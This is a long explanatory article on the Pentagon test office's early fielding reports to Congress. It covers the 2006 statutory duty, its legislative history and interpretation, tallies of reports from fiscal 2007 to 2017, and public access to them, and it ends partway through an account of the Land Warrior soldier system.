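# Early fielding reports: what the Pentagon's test office tells Congress when weapons deploy before operational testing is finished

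## Why are weapons tested by their users, and how can one deploy before the test is done?

The Pentagon's test office sends Congress an early fielding report when the military puts a major weapon to operational use before deciding to buy it in full quantity. Congress created this requirement in October 2006 by amending *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. The test office, formally the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees operational testing, in which ordinary troops try out a weapon under conditions close to combat. It reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. A weapon that deploys early may go to war before that testing is finished, or even started.

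### What troops find that engineers miss

Contractors and government engineers do developmental testing first, to get feedback on a design before production starts. This definition comes from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The engineers measure a prototype against its specifications and change what falls short.

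Operational testing comes later. The U.S. Code defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use by "typical military users". The requirement for typical users affects who can take part in a test. When the Air Force tested a radar upgrade for the E-3 AWACS, its airborne early-warning aircraft, the test office insisted on a cross section of ordinary crew members and kept out people who had flown the engineering sorties. This example is from GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a study of how the test office had affected 13 weapon programs.

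The Javelin antitank missile, another of the 13, shows the difference between the two kinds of testing. The Army judged it suitable for combat after its initial operational test in 1993. The test office disagreed and backed the Army's own operational testers in demanding another test. This time soldiers had to carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Missiles they had carried failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed external restraining pin and wiring harness. The problem might well have gone unnoticed if the missiles had come to the range in crates. The Army redesigned the pin and harness assembly.

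While working on the test plan, the test office also noticed that the Army had not written tactics for the Javelin, which an engineering test would not normally reveal. The Army made more than 50 design changes after the 1993 test, argued that technical tests were enough to clear them, and planned no operational test of the changed missile until more than a year into full-rate production. The test office insisted on an operational test before the production decision in 1997, and the missile did well in it.

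Developmental tests often take place in easier conditions than combat. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, a review of programs under test in 2013, gives several examples. Early tests of one submarine sonar took place in benign waters and did not reveal a coding fault that made ships nearly impossible to detect where echoes were strong. The fault was discovered only hours before the operational test. Every MALD-J, a small air-launched decoy that also jams radar, met its navigation requirement in developmental testing, but several had navigation errors on a more demanding open-air range, for reasons that are classified.

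The same review suggests, though, that better engineering tests would have caught many of the problems found in operational testing, and that only some needed soldiers to find them. DOT&E counted 44 programs with significant problems that bore on operational testing. In 12 of them, the problems surfaced only in operational testing, and the Director thought most such late discoveries "entirely avoidable" if developers had tested more thoroughly. He also said developers could have found and fixed about 90 percent of the 400-odd cybersecurity vulnerabilities that operational tests had exposed over two years. These findings are a reason to improve engineering tests, but they don't help a unit that receives a weapon before its operational test is done.

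### Effective, suitable, survivable

The test office sums up its findings in three main judgments.

Under the Pentagon definition that GAO gives, a weapon is *effective* if representative personnel can do their mission with it in the environment where they expect to fight, taking account of tactics and the enemy threat. Meeting the specification is not enough, as the C-17 transport aircraft shows. It was supposed to drop a brigade of paratroopers while flying in close formation. The Air Force wanted to test this after the full-rate production decision, but the test office forced a trial beforehand. The trial showed that turbulence behind the aircraft could make parachutes swing, partly deflate or collapse, and in 1997 the Army had still not approved mass drops from C-17s in close formation.

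A weapon is *suitable* if a unit can practically use it in the field, which depends on how often it breaks, how easily mechanics can repair it, whether it is safe, whether the unit can transport it and whether it works alongside other equipment. A weapon can be effective and still do badly on suitability. The Navy found its ASPJ, a jammer that protects aircraft from missiles, effective against the type of missile that had shot down an American F-16 over Bosnia in 1995, but independent scrutiny confirmed continuing worries about the jammer's reliability.

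*Survivable* means that the system, and above all the people in it, can withstand attack. Most of the evidence comes from live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at the real system. The U.S. Code requires them to use munitions that the system would be likely to meet in combat, and to load the target with the fuel and explosives it would normally carry. According to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, Air Force colonel James Burton struggled for years to get the Army to test its Bradley infantry fighting vehicle this way, with live antitank weapons fired at a fuelled and armed vehicle. Congress made live-fire testing a legal requirement in 1986. DOT&E has since added a fourth word, "lethal", which appears beside the other three in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

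### Why Congress wanted an outside examiner

Before 1983 the services tested their own weapons, and the people supervising the tests were often the people promoting the weapons. Senator David Pryor of Arkansas, the main author of the bill that created the test office, compared the Pentagon to a student "grading its own exam paper", according to POGO's *Mr. Trump, Don’t Forget to Nominate a Tough Operational Testing Director*. In the Heritage Foundation's *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a congressional staffer went further, saying that these students also made up the exams. Pryor was a Democrat and Heritage is a conservative think tank, so the distrust was not limited to one party.

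Senator William Roth offered a more charitable explanation at a hearing on June 23, 1983. He argued that a weapon program "creates a momentum of its own", in a statement reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019). The contractor wants to reach production quickly, and so do the officers and civilians whose reputations depend on the program. Testing can suffer even when everyone is honest. Roth did not think haste was all bad, provided that somebody independent checked what the weapon could do.

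GAO's witnesses testified on the same day. According to GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), the Pentagon was fielding major weapons "with little or no knowledge of their actual performance capabilities". GAO worried, as Roth did, that program pressures led decision-makers to neglect test results. But it also blamed a shortage of test equipment, chiefly aerial targets and devices that simulate enemy electronic warfare, which a new supervisor would not fix by himself.

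Congress created the office over what the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* calls "vehement objections" from Pentagon leaders and the defense industry. The founding act dates from September 24, 1983, according to the source note in the U.S. Code. POGO traces the office to embarrassments such as the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. GAO attributes its creation to conflicts of interest that led to inadequate tests, and in turn to weapons that performed poorly in the field.

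Under the U.S. Code, the President appoints the Director from civilian life and the Senate confirms the choice. The Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, can take views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, and cannot have any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice. The services still conduct the operational tests, but the Director must now approve the plan in writing before a test of a major program begins, and writes a separate evaluation when it ends. The contractor's employees cannot take part in the test unless the military plans to have them operate or support the weapon in combat.

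People have disputed ever since whether this was worth the trouble. A Pentagon advisory panel complained in 1993 of unnecessary oversight and excessive reporting. In its 13 case studies, GAO found that the office had made realistic and thorough testing more likely, but program and service officials often thought the extra time and money were poorly spent. The study is fairly good evidence that the office changed tests, but it cannot establish how many bad weapons the office kept away from troops. GAO itself said the office's deterrent effect could not be quantified.

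### The normal order, and what it leaves open

A program normally goes through development first. The Pentagon official who approves the main development phase also decides how many units the contractor will build in *low-rate initial production*, the small first batch. Under the U.S. Code, this batch is meant to supply realistic units for the operational test, establish a production line, and let output rise in an orderly way toward the full rate. The batch may exceed 10 percent of the planned total, but the Secretary must then give Congress the reasons. Warships and military satellites have a looser rule, which sets the low rate at the minimum that is feasible and preserves the industrial base.

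Troops then use units from that first batch in the *initial operational test*. Computer modeling and paper analysis cannot substitute for it. Afterwards the Director writes the *pre-production report*, which official papers call the "Beyond Low-Rate Initial Production" report. It gives the Director's opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The U.S. Code entitles the defense committees of Congress to the same text that the Secretary received, though the Secretary may attach comments.

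The last step is the *full-rate production decision*, the decision to buy beyond the first batch. The Pentagon cannot make it until the committees have received the report, but nothing in this sequence requires the report to be favorable. POGO points to the F-35 fighter as a program that went ahead despite what the Director described as serious deficiencies.

All of these conditions concern buying. The central sentence of the statute forbids a major weapon program to "proceed beyond low-rate initial production" before the initial operational test is complete, but it does not restrict where the first batch may go in the meantime. That batch consists of real weapons, because a realistic test needs units built like the ones troops will eventually carry. By the time the test is due, a service may therefore own a number of working missiles, aircraft or vehicles, and nothing in the testing statute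 stops a commander from taking them to war. GAO noted in 1997 that the test office had no duty to report to Congress on whether a new system was effective and suitable before it reached the field. The 2006 amendment required a report when a system is fielded before the test is complete, but did not prohibit such fielding.

### Why a weapon goes early

The most obvious reason to deploy a system before operational testing is finished is an urgent request from a war zone. The Pentagon's Automated Biometric Identification System, a database that matches fingerprints and other biometric records against those of known or suspected adversaries, began with such a request. It is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but it shows how long testing can be delayed. By 2013, according to DOT&E, the system had existed for more than ten years without any formal operational test.

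Weapons also deploy early when a ship or an air squadron is due to leave with a new system already on board, and the commander is unwilling to remove it or hold back the crew until testers have finished. Early deployment can also prevent testing. The test office had encouraged trials of Joint STARS, an aircraft that tracks ground targets by radar, during exercises at the Army's National Training Center, but they did not take place because the military sent the system to Bosnia.

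A weapon can also deploy before testing is done when a unit borrows a prototype for an experiment and its commander wants to keep it. Faster purchasing routes, which aim to field prototypes within about five years, make this more likely.

The case for early use is often strong. The right comparison for a flawed weapon is whatever the troops would otherwise have, which may be nothing, and a finished weapon can take many years to arrive. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. The biometric database also supports early use. When an upgrade in August 2013 cut off some of its most important users, the responsible agency's director recommended going back to the old version, which had never had a formal operational test.

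Troops who deploy a weapon before operational testing is finished give up knowledge of where it fails. In its mission statement, DOT&E describes adequate testing as a way to let troops plan missions around a weapon's "demonstrated performance". Without that testing, they have to plan from the specification and the developer's own test results.

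## What does the law require when a weapon is used early?

A single sentence in Title 10, paragraph (5) of section 4171(b), requires a report on a weapon that troops use early. That paragraph depends on the three before it.

### The wording

Under section 4171(b)(2) of the U.S. Code, the Director prepares the report "at the conclusion" of operational testing, to judge whether the testing was adequate and whether the items "actually tested" are effective and suitable. The Director may add other information about what the items can do, based on the testing.

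The words "actually tested" limit the opinion to the version that troops tried, which matters when the design is still changing. For example, an opinion based on the Javelin's 1993 test would have described a different missile from the one soldiers later carried. The paragraph also leaves out survivability, which is covered in a neighboring section on live-fire testing.

Under paragraph (3), the report goes to the Secretary of Defense, two under secretaries (one for buying and maintaining weapons, one for research) and the "congressional defense committees", which are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers. The committees must receive the same report as the Secretary, in "precisely the same form and with precisely the same content". The Secretary cannot edit it or replace it with a summary, so senior officials cannot soften a bad finding before it reaches Congress.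 The rule does not give the public access to classified reports, which remain classified when they go to the committees.

Paragraph (4) makes this report, the pre-production report, a condition of the full-rate production decision.

Paragraph (5) covers weapons fielded early. It applies if, before the full-rate production decision, a decision is made to "proceed to operational use" of a program or to "make procurement funds available" for it. The Director must then send the paragraph (2) report on that program to the Secretary and the defense committees "as soon as practicable" after that decision.

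The early report is legally a paragraph (2) report, so the rule about identical text should apply to it too, although paragraph (5) does not repeat the rule. A 2017 law also allows, but does not require, the head of a military service to send the committees a comparison of the new equipment's performance with that of the equipment it replaces, alongside a paragraph (2) report. For a weapon that deploys early, that comparison could be more useful to Congress than an evaluation of the new weapon alone.

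The sentence covers a decision "within the Department of Defense" without specifying whose, so a decision by a military service seems to count as much as one by the Secretary. The section does not define operational use. A combat deployment plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a unit that keeps a few prototypes after an exercise has "proceeded" to operational use. Paragraph (5) also does not require the person who makes the decision to tell the Director about it.

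The duty in subsection (b) applies only to major defense acquisition programs, whether or not they buy a weapon system. Subsection (a), which forbids full production before the initial operational test, applies to major programs that buy one. Programs on the rapid acquisition pathway are not legally classed as major defense acquisition programs, so subsection (b) does not cover them.

### How Congress came to write it

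The section dates from November 1989, when it was numbered 2399. For its first 17 years, it required the Director to report to Congress on a program only when operational testing ended.

In 2003, Congress gave the Director access to operational records on items that the military deployed before completing their operational tests, so that the Director could finish the evaluation. Wifcon's *Access to information relevant to items deployed under rapid acquisition procedures*, a page on a website about federal contracting, reprints the provision with the explanations that Congress published. The Secretary of Defense would decide when and how to provide the access. The Senate had proposed the provision, and the House accepted it with an amendment. It did not require the Director to tell Congress anything before the evaluation was complete.

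Congress created the reporting duty in section 231 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2007, the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending. The House passed its bill on May 11, 2006, and the Senate followed on June 22 (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The two chambers approved a compromise on September 29 and 30, and it became law on October 17 as *Public Law 109–364* (U.S. Congress, 2006).

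Section 231 of the House's original bill, *HR 5122*, would have changed the verdict that the Director gives at the end of testing, but it did not require an early fielding report. The Director could have found a weapon effective and suitable by the users' own standards "as reflected in the requirements process", or "operationally acceptable under certain restricted conditions".

A middle verdict like this has some appeal for a weapon that troops need quickly. A commander would want to know, for example, if a vehicle was good enough for paved roads but useless in mountains. But the other half of the House text would have tied the Director's judgment to the military's written requirements, and a weapon can meet those requirements and still fail in use.

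The final act contains neither phrase. It kept the old question of whether the weapon is effective and suitable, allowed the Director to add information on its capabilities, and created the early report. Section 231 of the Senate committee's version was about missile defense funding, so the section number doesn't show where the new duty came from. Congress probably added it after the House vote, either elsewhere in the Senate's bill or in the conference that merged the two bills.

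The House's section called for a review of how the Pentagon should test equipment it buys by faster routes, and that part did survive in some form. In DOT&E's *FY 2006 Annual Report* (2006), Charles McQueary, who had become Director in July 2006, listed both the review and the early report among his new duties. His account suggests why Congress wanted them together. He praised "heroic efforts" to test and deliver defenses against roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but complained that in other cases fielding was too slow, or that the military had fielded systems that were not effective or not suitable. Both complaints were reasonable, and a rule banning early use would have made the delays worse.

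### The report cannot stop the deployment

The main difference between the two reports is that the Pentagon cannot lawfully decide on full production without a pre-production report, whereas the troops keep the weapon and the program continues even if the Director does not send an early fielding report. Paragraph (5) requires the report after the decision, sets no penalty for a late one, and does not suspend the deployment while the Director writes it.

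The law also sets no fixed deadline for the early report, although it does set one for the policy review in the same section. The House bill allowed nine months for that review, and McQueary wrote in December 2006 that the law required him to finish it within the next seven. How soon an early report is practicable presumably depends on how much testing has taken place and how busy the office is. In 2006, the office had about 45 government staff and was overseeing 293 programs.

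There is a decent argument for letting the report come after deployment. If soldiers are dying for lack of equipment, a test office with a veto would be responsible for what happens while they wait. A later report can still lead the Secretary to restrict how troops use the weapon or order repairs, and the Appropriations committees to attach conditions to the next year's money.

This argument is much weaker when nobody is in a hurry. A ship's departure date is often known long in advance, so a report before the decision to sail with a new system would cause little delay. McQueary seems to have wanted something similar. He wrote that his office must give decision-makers assessments that help them when they are considering a system for early use, which means before they have decided. Paragraph (5) doesn't prevent a Director from doing this, but the law doesn't require it.

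### The report covers a test that has not finished

Paragraph (5) calls for a report that, under paragraph (2), the Director prepares at the conclusion of testing. The two paragraphs do not fit together well, because a weapon that deploys early has often not finished testing.

The more sensible reading is that the Director should answer paragraph (2)'s questions from whatever evidence exists at the time. A Director could instead wait for the test to end, on the ground that no earlier report was practicable, but that would make the duty nearly pointless because the committees would be about to get the pre-production report anyway.

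DOT&E's practice fits this reading. Its *Congressional Reports Overview*, which covers fiscal 2007, lists pre-production reports separately from early fielding reports, the earliest of which dates from April 2007, six months after the act. That report concerns Land Warrior, a set of electronics that infantry soldiers wear.

At this stage, the Director will often have to report that testing so far has not been adequate, in which case the results cannot confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable. Most of the early report's value then lies in the additional information that section 231 also allowed. A Director who cannot give an overall verdict on a radio, for example, can still tell Congress that it works in open country but loses contact in towns. It is hard to know whether Congress added the two provisions together to make early reports more useful in this way.

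The Director can draw on several sources for an early report. McQueary planned to follow contractor tests and early developmental tests more closely, and thought they could yield useful information on a weapon's limits, "albeit with less confidence", if testers added some realism. The 2003 access rule gives the Director access to records from units that already have the weapon. The ban on substituting computer modeling or paper analysis applies only to the initial operational test, so a Director may include such analysis in an early report as additional evidence.

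Still, these sources are a poor substitute for the full test. McQueary reported that 9 of the 26 pre-production reports from the previous three years had found the system not suitable. When a report did find the system suitable, it was often because of follow-on testing done after the initial operational test had exposed deficiencies. The initial test therefore regularly found faults that earlier work had missed or failed to fix, and an early report usually has to be written without its results.

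Readers should therefore trust good news in an early report less than bad news. A weapon may have done well so far because its tests were easy, but one that breaks down in easy tests is unlikely to do better in combat unless the developer fixes it first.

### Does buying the first batch count?

The second trigger, making procurement funds available, is harder to interpret than operational use. The Pentagon normally pays for low-rate production with procurement funds, so paragraph (5), read literally, requires a report on almost every major program as soon as money for the first batch becomes available. Because Congress provides procurement money year by year, a strict reader could even argue that each new release of funds requires another report.

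DOT&E has not issued a report for every first batch. Its *Activity Summary* for fiscal 2007 counts 288 programs under oversight and three early fielding reports. The comparison is rough because the 288 included 43 information systems, as well as programs at every stage from early development to full production, and the Pentagon had funded many of them before the reporting duty existed. But the yearly number of reports has stayed small since, which would be hard to explain if every first batch triggered one.

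McQueary restated both triggers in 2006, and the fiscal 2007 overview did so again, but neither text explains whether money for low-rate production is enough by itself to require a report. The office's only hint is the name: McQueary put the duty under the heading "Reports at early fielding", and the office has called the documents early fielding reports. But the statute does not use that phrase, and one of the two triggers has nothing to do with fielding.

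Under a narrow reading, procurement money should count only when it buys equipment for troops to use rather than for the test. The argument for this reading is based on the law's purpose. The operational test uses units from the first batch, so if funding that batch required a report, the Director would have to evaluate a weapon the testers did not yet have, and Congress would receive many nearly empty reports.

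The wording suggests a broader reading. Congress joined the two triggers with "or", and the narrow reading would make the second nearly redundant, because the Pentagon rarely buys equipment for troops without also deciding that they will use it. The sentence also applies specifically to the period before the full-rate decision, when the Pentagon funds low-rate production.

The literal reading seems grammatically stronger, but the narrow one makes better use of the Director's time. Neither deals well with the case that should worry Congress most, in which the Pentagon buys a large part of the planned total at the "low" rate before testing is finished. Paragraph (5) has no threshold that would cover this case, such as requiring a report when the first batch passes a certain share of the total.

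### An invented example

Suppose the Army is developing a truck-mounted missile launcher as a major program through the ordinary acquisition process. It plans to buy 400 launchers, starting with a batch of 40. All the dates below are made up.

| Date | What happens | What section 4171 requires |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | The Pentagon releases procurement money for the first 20 launchers. | Read literally, an early fielding report. In practice, probably nothing. |
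| June 2028 | The Director approves the operational test plan in writing. | The test could not begin without this approval. |
| September 2028 | The Army decides to send six launchers to a unit overseas. | The Director now owes an early fielding report as soon as practicable. The Army does not have to wait for it. |
| October 2028 | The launchers arrive and the unit starts to use them. | Nothing further. |
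| January 2029 | The Director sends the early fielding report. | The Secretary and the four committees get the same text. The Army does not have to change anything. |
| March to May 2029 | Soldiers carry out the initial operational test. | The Pentagon cannot go beyond low-rate production until they finish. |
| September 2029 | The Director sends the pre-production report. | Once the committees have it, the Pentagon may decide on full production, whatever the report concludes. |
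| October 2029 | The Pentagon approves full-rate production. | Later deployments do not require an early fielding report. |

In this example, the unit has used the launchers for three months before Congress hears from the Director, and for about eleven months before it hears the results of a full operational test. The four-month gap between the Army's decision and the early report is a guess, and the law would allow a shorter or longer one.

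The law required the Director's September report before the October production decision, but not the January 2029 report.

Small changes in the dates change what Congress receives. If the Army had kept the launchers at home until November 2029, the deployment would not have required an early report, because the full-rate decision would already have come. If the Army had decided to deploy them in August 2029, after the test but before the pre-production report, one report could probably have met both requirements, since the statute describes them in the same words.

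The early report of January 2029 should not satisfy the condition for full production, even if a program office cites those shared words to claim that it does. Subsection (a) separately bars full production until the initial operational test is complete, and paragraph (2) places the report after testing.

### Changes since 2006

Congress has amended the section several times without changing the duty to report on early fielding. In 2011 it redefined which programs must finish an initial operational test before full production, and in 2017 it added parts of the missile defense system to that group. A 2019 amendment updated the titles of the under secretaries who receive the reports. An act of January 2021 renumbered section 2399 as section 4171, effective at the start of 2022. OpenJurist's *10 USC 2399*, a copy of the old section, states the duty in the same words as the present code.

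At the end of 2021, a separate law ended many reports federal agencies owed Congress. The note in the U.S. Code applies that cutoff to the section's provisions on the Director's annual report and does not mention early fielding reports. PolicyRisk's *§4171 Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, an unofficial copy of the code updated on September 22, 2026, lists no amendment to the section after 2021.

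The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, also left the text unchanged. But its section 218, which PolicyRisk reprints, creates an alternative testing route that exempts programs from the initial operational test. The route covers new programs for software and certain hardware, as well as programs the Secretary designates after the Pentagon issues guidance, which was due within 180 days. The Director has unrestricted access to these programs' raw test data and must evaluate it throughout each program's life, but cannot require a particular test plan or require that tests be approved in advance. The Director summarizes the results in the annual report.

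Section 218 does not mention paragraph (5), so the Director arguably still owes Congress an early fielding report if troops start using a major weapon from this route before the full-rate decision. But the weapon may never undergo an initial operational test. The Secretary can also exempt these programs from any other test "documentation or approval process" that the Secretary finds inconsistent with the new route. It is unclear whether this power covers the Director's report to Congress, though there is fair reason to think it does not, because the reporting duty falls on the Director rather than the program.

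## How many reports have been written, and who can read them?

DOT&E sent Congress 40 early fielding reports from fiscal 2007 through fiscal 2017, an average of fewer than four a year. That total is the sum of the yearly figures in the office's annual reports. Fiscal 2007 began in October 2006, about two weeks before the reporting requirement became law.

In the table, "not stated" means that DOT&E listed a report's title and date without indicating whether the public could read it.

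| Fiscal year | Reports sent to Congress | Systems | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3 | Land Warrior soldier electronics; Stryker Mobile Gun System, a wheeled vehicle with a large gun; Mk 48 submarine torpedo with a new sonar (CBASS) | Summary letter for Land Warrior only; the other two are classified |
| 2008 | 3 | Excalibur guided artillery shell; Virginia class submarine; San Antonio class amphibious ship | Summary letters for Excalibur and the San Antonio class; Virginia class is classified |
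| 2009 | 4 | Air Force battle command center (two reports); MC-12W surveillance aircraft; Army ERMP drone | Not stated |
| 2010 | 1 | Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship | Not stated |
| 2011 | 4 | Mk 48 torpedo with new software; Navy satellite terminal; MQ-8B drone helicopter; Precision Lethality Mk 82 bomb | Not stated |
| 2012 | 2 | Mk 54 lightweight torpedo with new software; Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a very large bomb for buried targets | Not stated |
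| 2013 | 3 | 20 mm gun for the MH-60 helicopter; Massive Ordnance Penetrator; Global Hawk Block 40 drone | Not stated |
| 2014 | 5, plus 1 not sent | Massive Ordnance Penetrator; Manpack radio; Littoral Combat Ship; towed sonar for surveillance ships; torpedo defense for surface ships | Not stated |
| 2015 | 5 | Not identified | Not established |
| 2016 | 5 | Not identified | Not established |
| 2017 | 5 | Not identified | Not established |
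| 2018–2025 | No count found | Not identified | Not established |

The last row is a gap in the record and does not mean zero. The label was still in use in fiscal 2017, when DOT&E counted five early fielding reports among the 17 it prepared for Congress and the Secretary. It is unclear whether the office still uses it. Even if the label has disappeared from recent lists, the reports may have continued under another name, because the office does rename its categories. It listed its pre-production reports as "Beyond Low-Rate Initial Production" reports through fiscal 2012, and a year later it called them "IOT&E Reports", named for the initial operational test.

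In DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2016, Michael Gilmore, then the Director, wrote that the office had published more than 20 early fielding reports since 2009. The yearly figures add up to 28 from January 2009 to September 2016, so his statement is correct but on the low side.

### What the count leaves out

The count of 40 includes only documents with a particular title, so it leaves out a good deal of other equipment that troops used early. The best example is the MRAP, a family of heavily armored trucks that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan to protect troops from roadside bombs. DOT&E reported to Congress on the MRAP in March 2010 and on an all-terrain version that June, but listed both as "special reports". It used the same heading in August 2011 for a Stryker vehicle with a new blast-resistant hull, which the Army was sending to Afghanistan that year.

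Other reports on equipment fielded early did not go to Congress. In September 2014, DOT&E reported on the "urgent materiel release" version of a guidance kit for artillery shells. The Army uses that term for equipment it issues before the normal approvals. DOT&E classed the report as an operational assessment and kept it inside the Pentagon. The office's annual reports do not explain how it decides whether to call a report an operational assessment or an early fielding report.

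The office has also used the early fielding label for some small items, such as the helicopter gun of 2013. The law requires these reports only for major programs, but the Director may add others to the oversight list. DOT&E said in its fiscal 2011 report that it adds programs for reasons such as being closely linked to a major program or making a big change to an existing system. The number of early fielding reports therefore depends partly on which programs the Director chooses to oversee.

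At least one early fielding report, on the JLENS radar balloon in 2014, did not go to Congress. There may have been another in 2010. In DOT&E's *FY 2010 Annual Report*, Gilmore described the Littoral Combat Ship report that the law required, then mentioned "another report" to the Secretary of Defense on the air defenses around Washington. The context suggests this was an early fielding report, but it is not on that year's list of reports to Congress. Either the office thought the law did not require it to send Congress these two reports, or Congress should have received them.

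The office does not identify secret programs in its public lists, which leaves another gap. For fiscal 2009, DOT&E wrote that it had prepared 14 reports for the Secretary and Congress, but its list contains 13. The difference might be a secret report, but a miscount is at least as likely.

### Which kinds of system recur

The 25 reports from fiscal 2007 to 2014 cover only 20 systems because the office reported on some of them more than once. It wrote three reports on the Massive Ordnance Penetrator in 18 months, and two each on the Littoral Combat Ship, the Mk 48 torpedo and the Air Force command center.

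Of the 25 reports, 12 cover Navy equipment, and half of those concern undersea warfare. Ships suit this kind of report because the first ship of a class joins the fleet when the builder finishes it, while the operational test can take years. The Navy tested the San Antonio class from 2007 through 2009, for example, and the early fielding report came out in May 2008. Two of the three torpedo reports concern new software for a weapon the fleet already carried, and the Navy can put software into service without building anything.

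The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan probably explain most of the reports from fiscal 2009. In September 2009 alone, the office reported on the MC-12W, the "quick reaction" version of the Army's drone, and an update to the command center for the Air Force's Middle East headquarters.

No fighter, bomber or tank appears among the 25, but the list of system types is incomplete. DOT&E's description of the reports since 2009 mentions countermeasures for helicopters and self-defense missiles for ships. Neither is on the lists up to 2014, so some of the ten reports from fiscal 2015 and 2016 must have covered them.

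### Who can read a report

The office has sent early fielding reports to more people than the law requires. In DOT&E's *FY 2008 Annual Report* (2008), Charles McQueary, Gilmore's predecessor, wrote that he had set up a classified website where military commanders could read the reports and had arranged a contact in each command that runs operations. By 2010, according to DOT&E, the services were also receiving the reports to help them decide whether to field a system, and the Pentagon's library of technical reports held copies. Sharing the reports this widely may matter more than meeting the legal requirement, because a commander can act on a warning the same day.

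The public gets much less than Congress does. For the first two years, the office printed its summary letters for early fielding reports in its annual report unless they were classified, and it withheld three of the six. In the same two years, it also withheld six of 17 summaries of pre-production and live-fire reports. The lists from fiscal 2009 on do not make clear which early fielding reports are classified. Some titles carry a note such as "with classified annex", and no early fielding report has one, but that is weak evidence that the public may read them.

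The office took even its annual reports off its website after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so outsiders may have struggled to find the first few lists of early fielding reports when they were new. The office later posted every volume from fiscal 1999 to 2009, according to POGO's *The Pentagon Director of Test and Evaluation Annual Report for FY2010*.

The other way to get the full texts is to request them under the Freedom of Information Act, which anyone can use to seek federal records. The Pentagon has posted online a large file of the test office's reports to Congress, released under case number 18-F-1830 and dated June 22, 2023 in its file name. It is unclear how many early fielding reports the file contains, but it is unlikely to have all 40 because the act exempts classified material.

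The first document in the file is DOT&E's *Follow-on Operational Test and Evaluation Report on Chemical, Biological, and Radiological Defense* (2012), a later report on the San Antonio class of ships rather than an early fielding report. Its full text gives details that a title on a list does not. A helicopter flew over the USS New York and sprayed a harmless substitute for mustard gas. Testers measured 12.7 milligrams per cubic meter at one point on the outside of the ship, which would have been a catastrophic level of real mustard gas, but the ship's filtered zones kept the vapor out. Only two ships in the class had working decontamination stations for casualties on stretchers. The crew decontaminated people at the required rate, but that rate is classified, so outside readers cannot judge how demanding it was.

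### The restricted edition

For fiscal 2021 the office produced two versions of its annual report. The public version left out information that earlier reports had included, and only Congress and the Pentagon could read the fuller one. The Pentagon marked the fuller version "controlled unclassified information", a category for material that is not secret but officials may withhold from the public. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the Secretary of Defense and Nickolas Guertin, then the Director, that the restriction would "be abused to avoid disclosure of failures in our major weapons programs". Guertin returned to a single public report in January 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges*.

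Guertin still defended the two versions, saying they had let him be more open with Congress and the Pentagon while protecting information about the programs. This is a fair point about Congress. But the office already had classified annexes for material that could help an enemy, so the new category mainly hid things the Pentagon had been willing to publish a year earlier.

The return to one edition matters because the annual report also describes early use that it does not label as early fielding. In the volume released in January 2023, Guertin criticized the F-35 program for sending "immature, deficient, and insufficiently tested" software to operational units before the aircraft had finished its initial operational test. He also reported that the Air Force and the command that defends North American airspace were using Warp Core, a data service made by Palantir, without any operational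 testing. These cases show that early use continued after 2017, regardless of what has happened to the early fielding reports.

### What the public cases can support

The 40 reports cover a nonrandom selection of the weapons that troops used early, and only a nonrandom subset of those reports is public. It is hard to tell which way this biases the evidence. The Pentagon has good reason to classify a report that describes how an enemy could defeat a weapon, so the public reports probably understate problems with survivability. But journalists and watchdog groups tend to ask for reports on programs already in trouble, which would make early fielding look worse than it is.

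This makes most percentages impossible to calculate. Suppose ten early fielding reports were public and eight of them found the weapon unsuitable. That is 80 percent of the public reports, but the share among all 40 could be anywhere from 20 percent, if none of the other 30 did, to 95 percent, if all of them did. Even the full set would not show whether early fielding causes problems, because commanders choose which weapons to take early. They may pick the ones that seem to work, or the ones they need so badly that they will accept faults.

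The named cases are also old. The latest dates from April 2014. All come from years when American troops were at war in Iraq, Afghanistan or both, so they are an unreliable guide to how the reporting duty works in peacetime.

Individual cases are much more useful. A public report shows what the Director told Congress about a weapon and when, and a reader can compare it with later tests of the same weapon. The lists alone show how many months before the pre-production report Congress received the early one: seven for the Navy's satellite terminal, eight for the Stryker gun vehicle, 19 for the Virginia class, 25 for the San Antonio class and 40 for the Army's drone, which had been renamed Gray Eagle by the second report. The first early fielding report on the Littoral Combat Ship went to Congress in July 2010, and by September 2014 the office had still not listed a pre-production report on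 the ship.

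## What did the reports find about Army equipment, and what happened next?

### A wearable computer goes to Iraq

DOT&E's first early fielding report covered Land Warrior, a computer and radio set for infantry soldiers on foot. It included a helmet display, navigation tools, a laser rangefinder, body armor and gear for carrying it all. Leaders could follow friendly troops on an electronic map and send text messages. The Army meant it for companies that ride in the Stryker, a wheeled armored vehicle, and sent it to Iraq with one battalion in 2007.

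The best evidence at that point came from a limited user test, a trial by soldiers that is smaller than the initial operational test. A Stryker infantry company ran squad, platoon and company missions with Land Warrior from September 5 to November 10, 2006. DOT&E wrote in *Land Warrior*, the program's entry in its fiscal 2006 annual report, that the equipment might help small units maneuver. It also noted that the test squads had five soldiers instead of nine. Contractors provided all the maintenance support, so the improvement in reliability might not last with only Army mechanics. The radio worked over just 500 to 700 meters in close or heavily vegetated terrain, and DOT&E asked the Army to extend its range.

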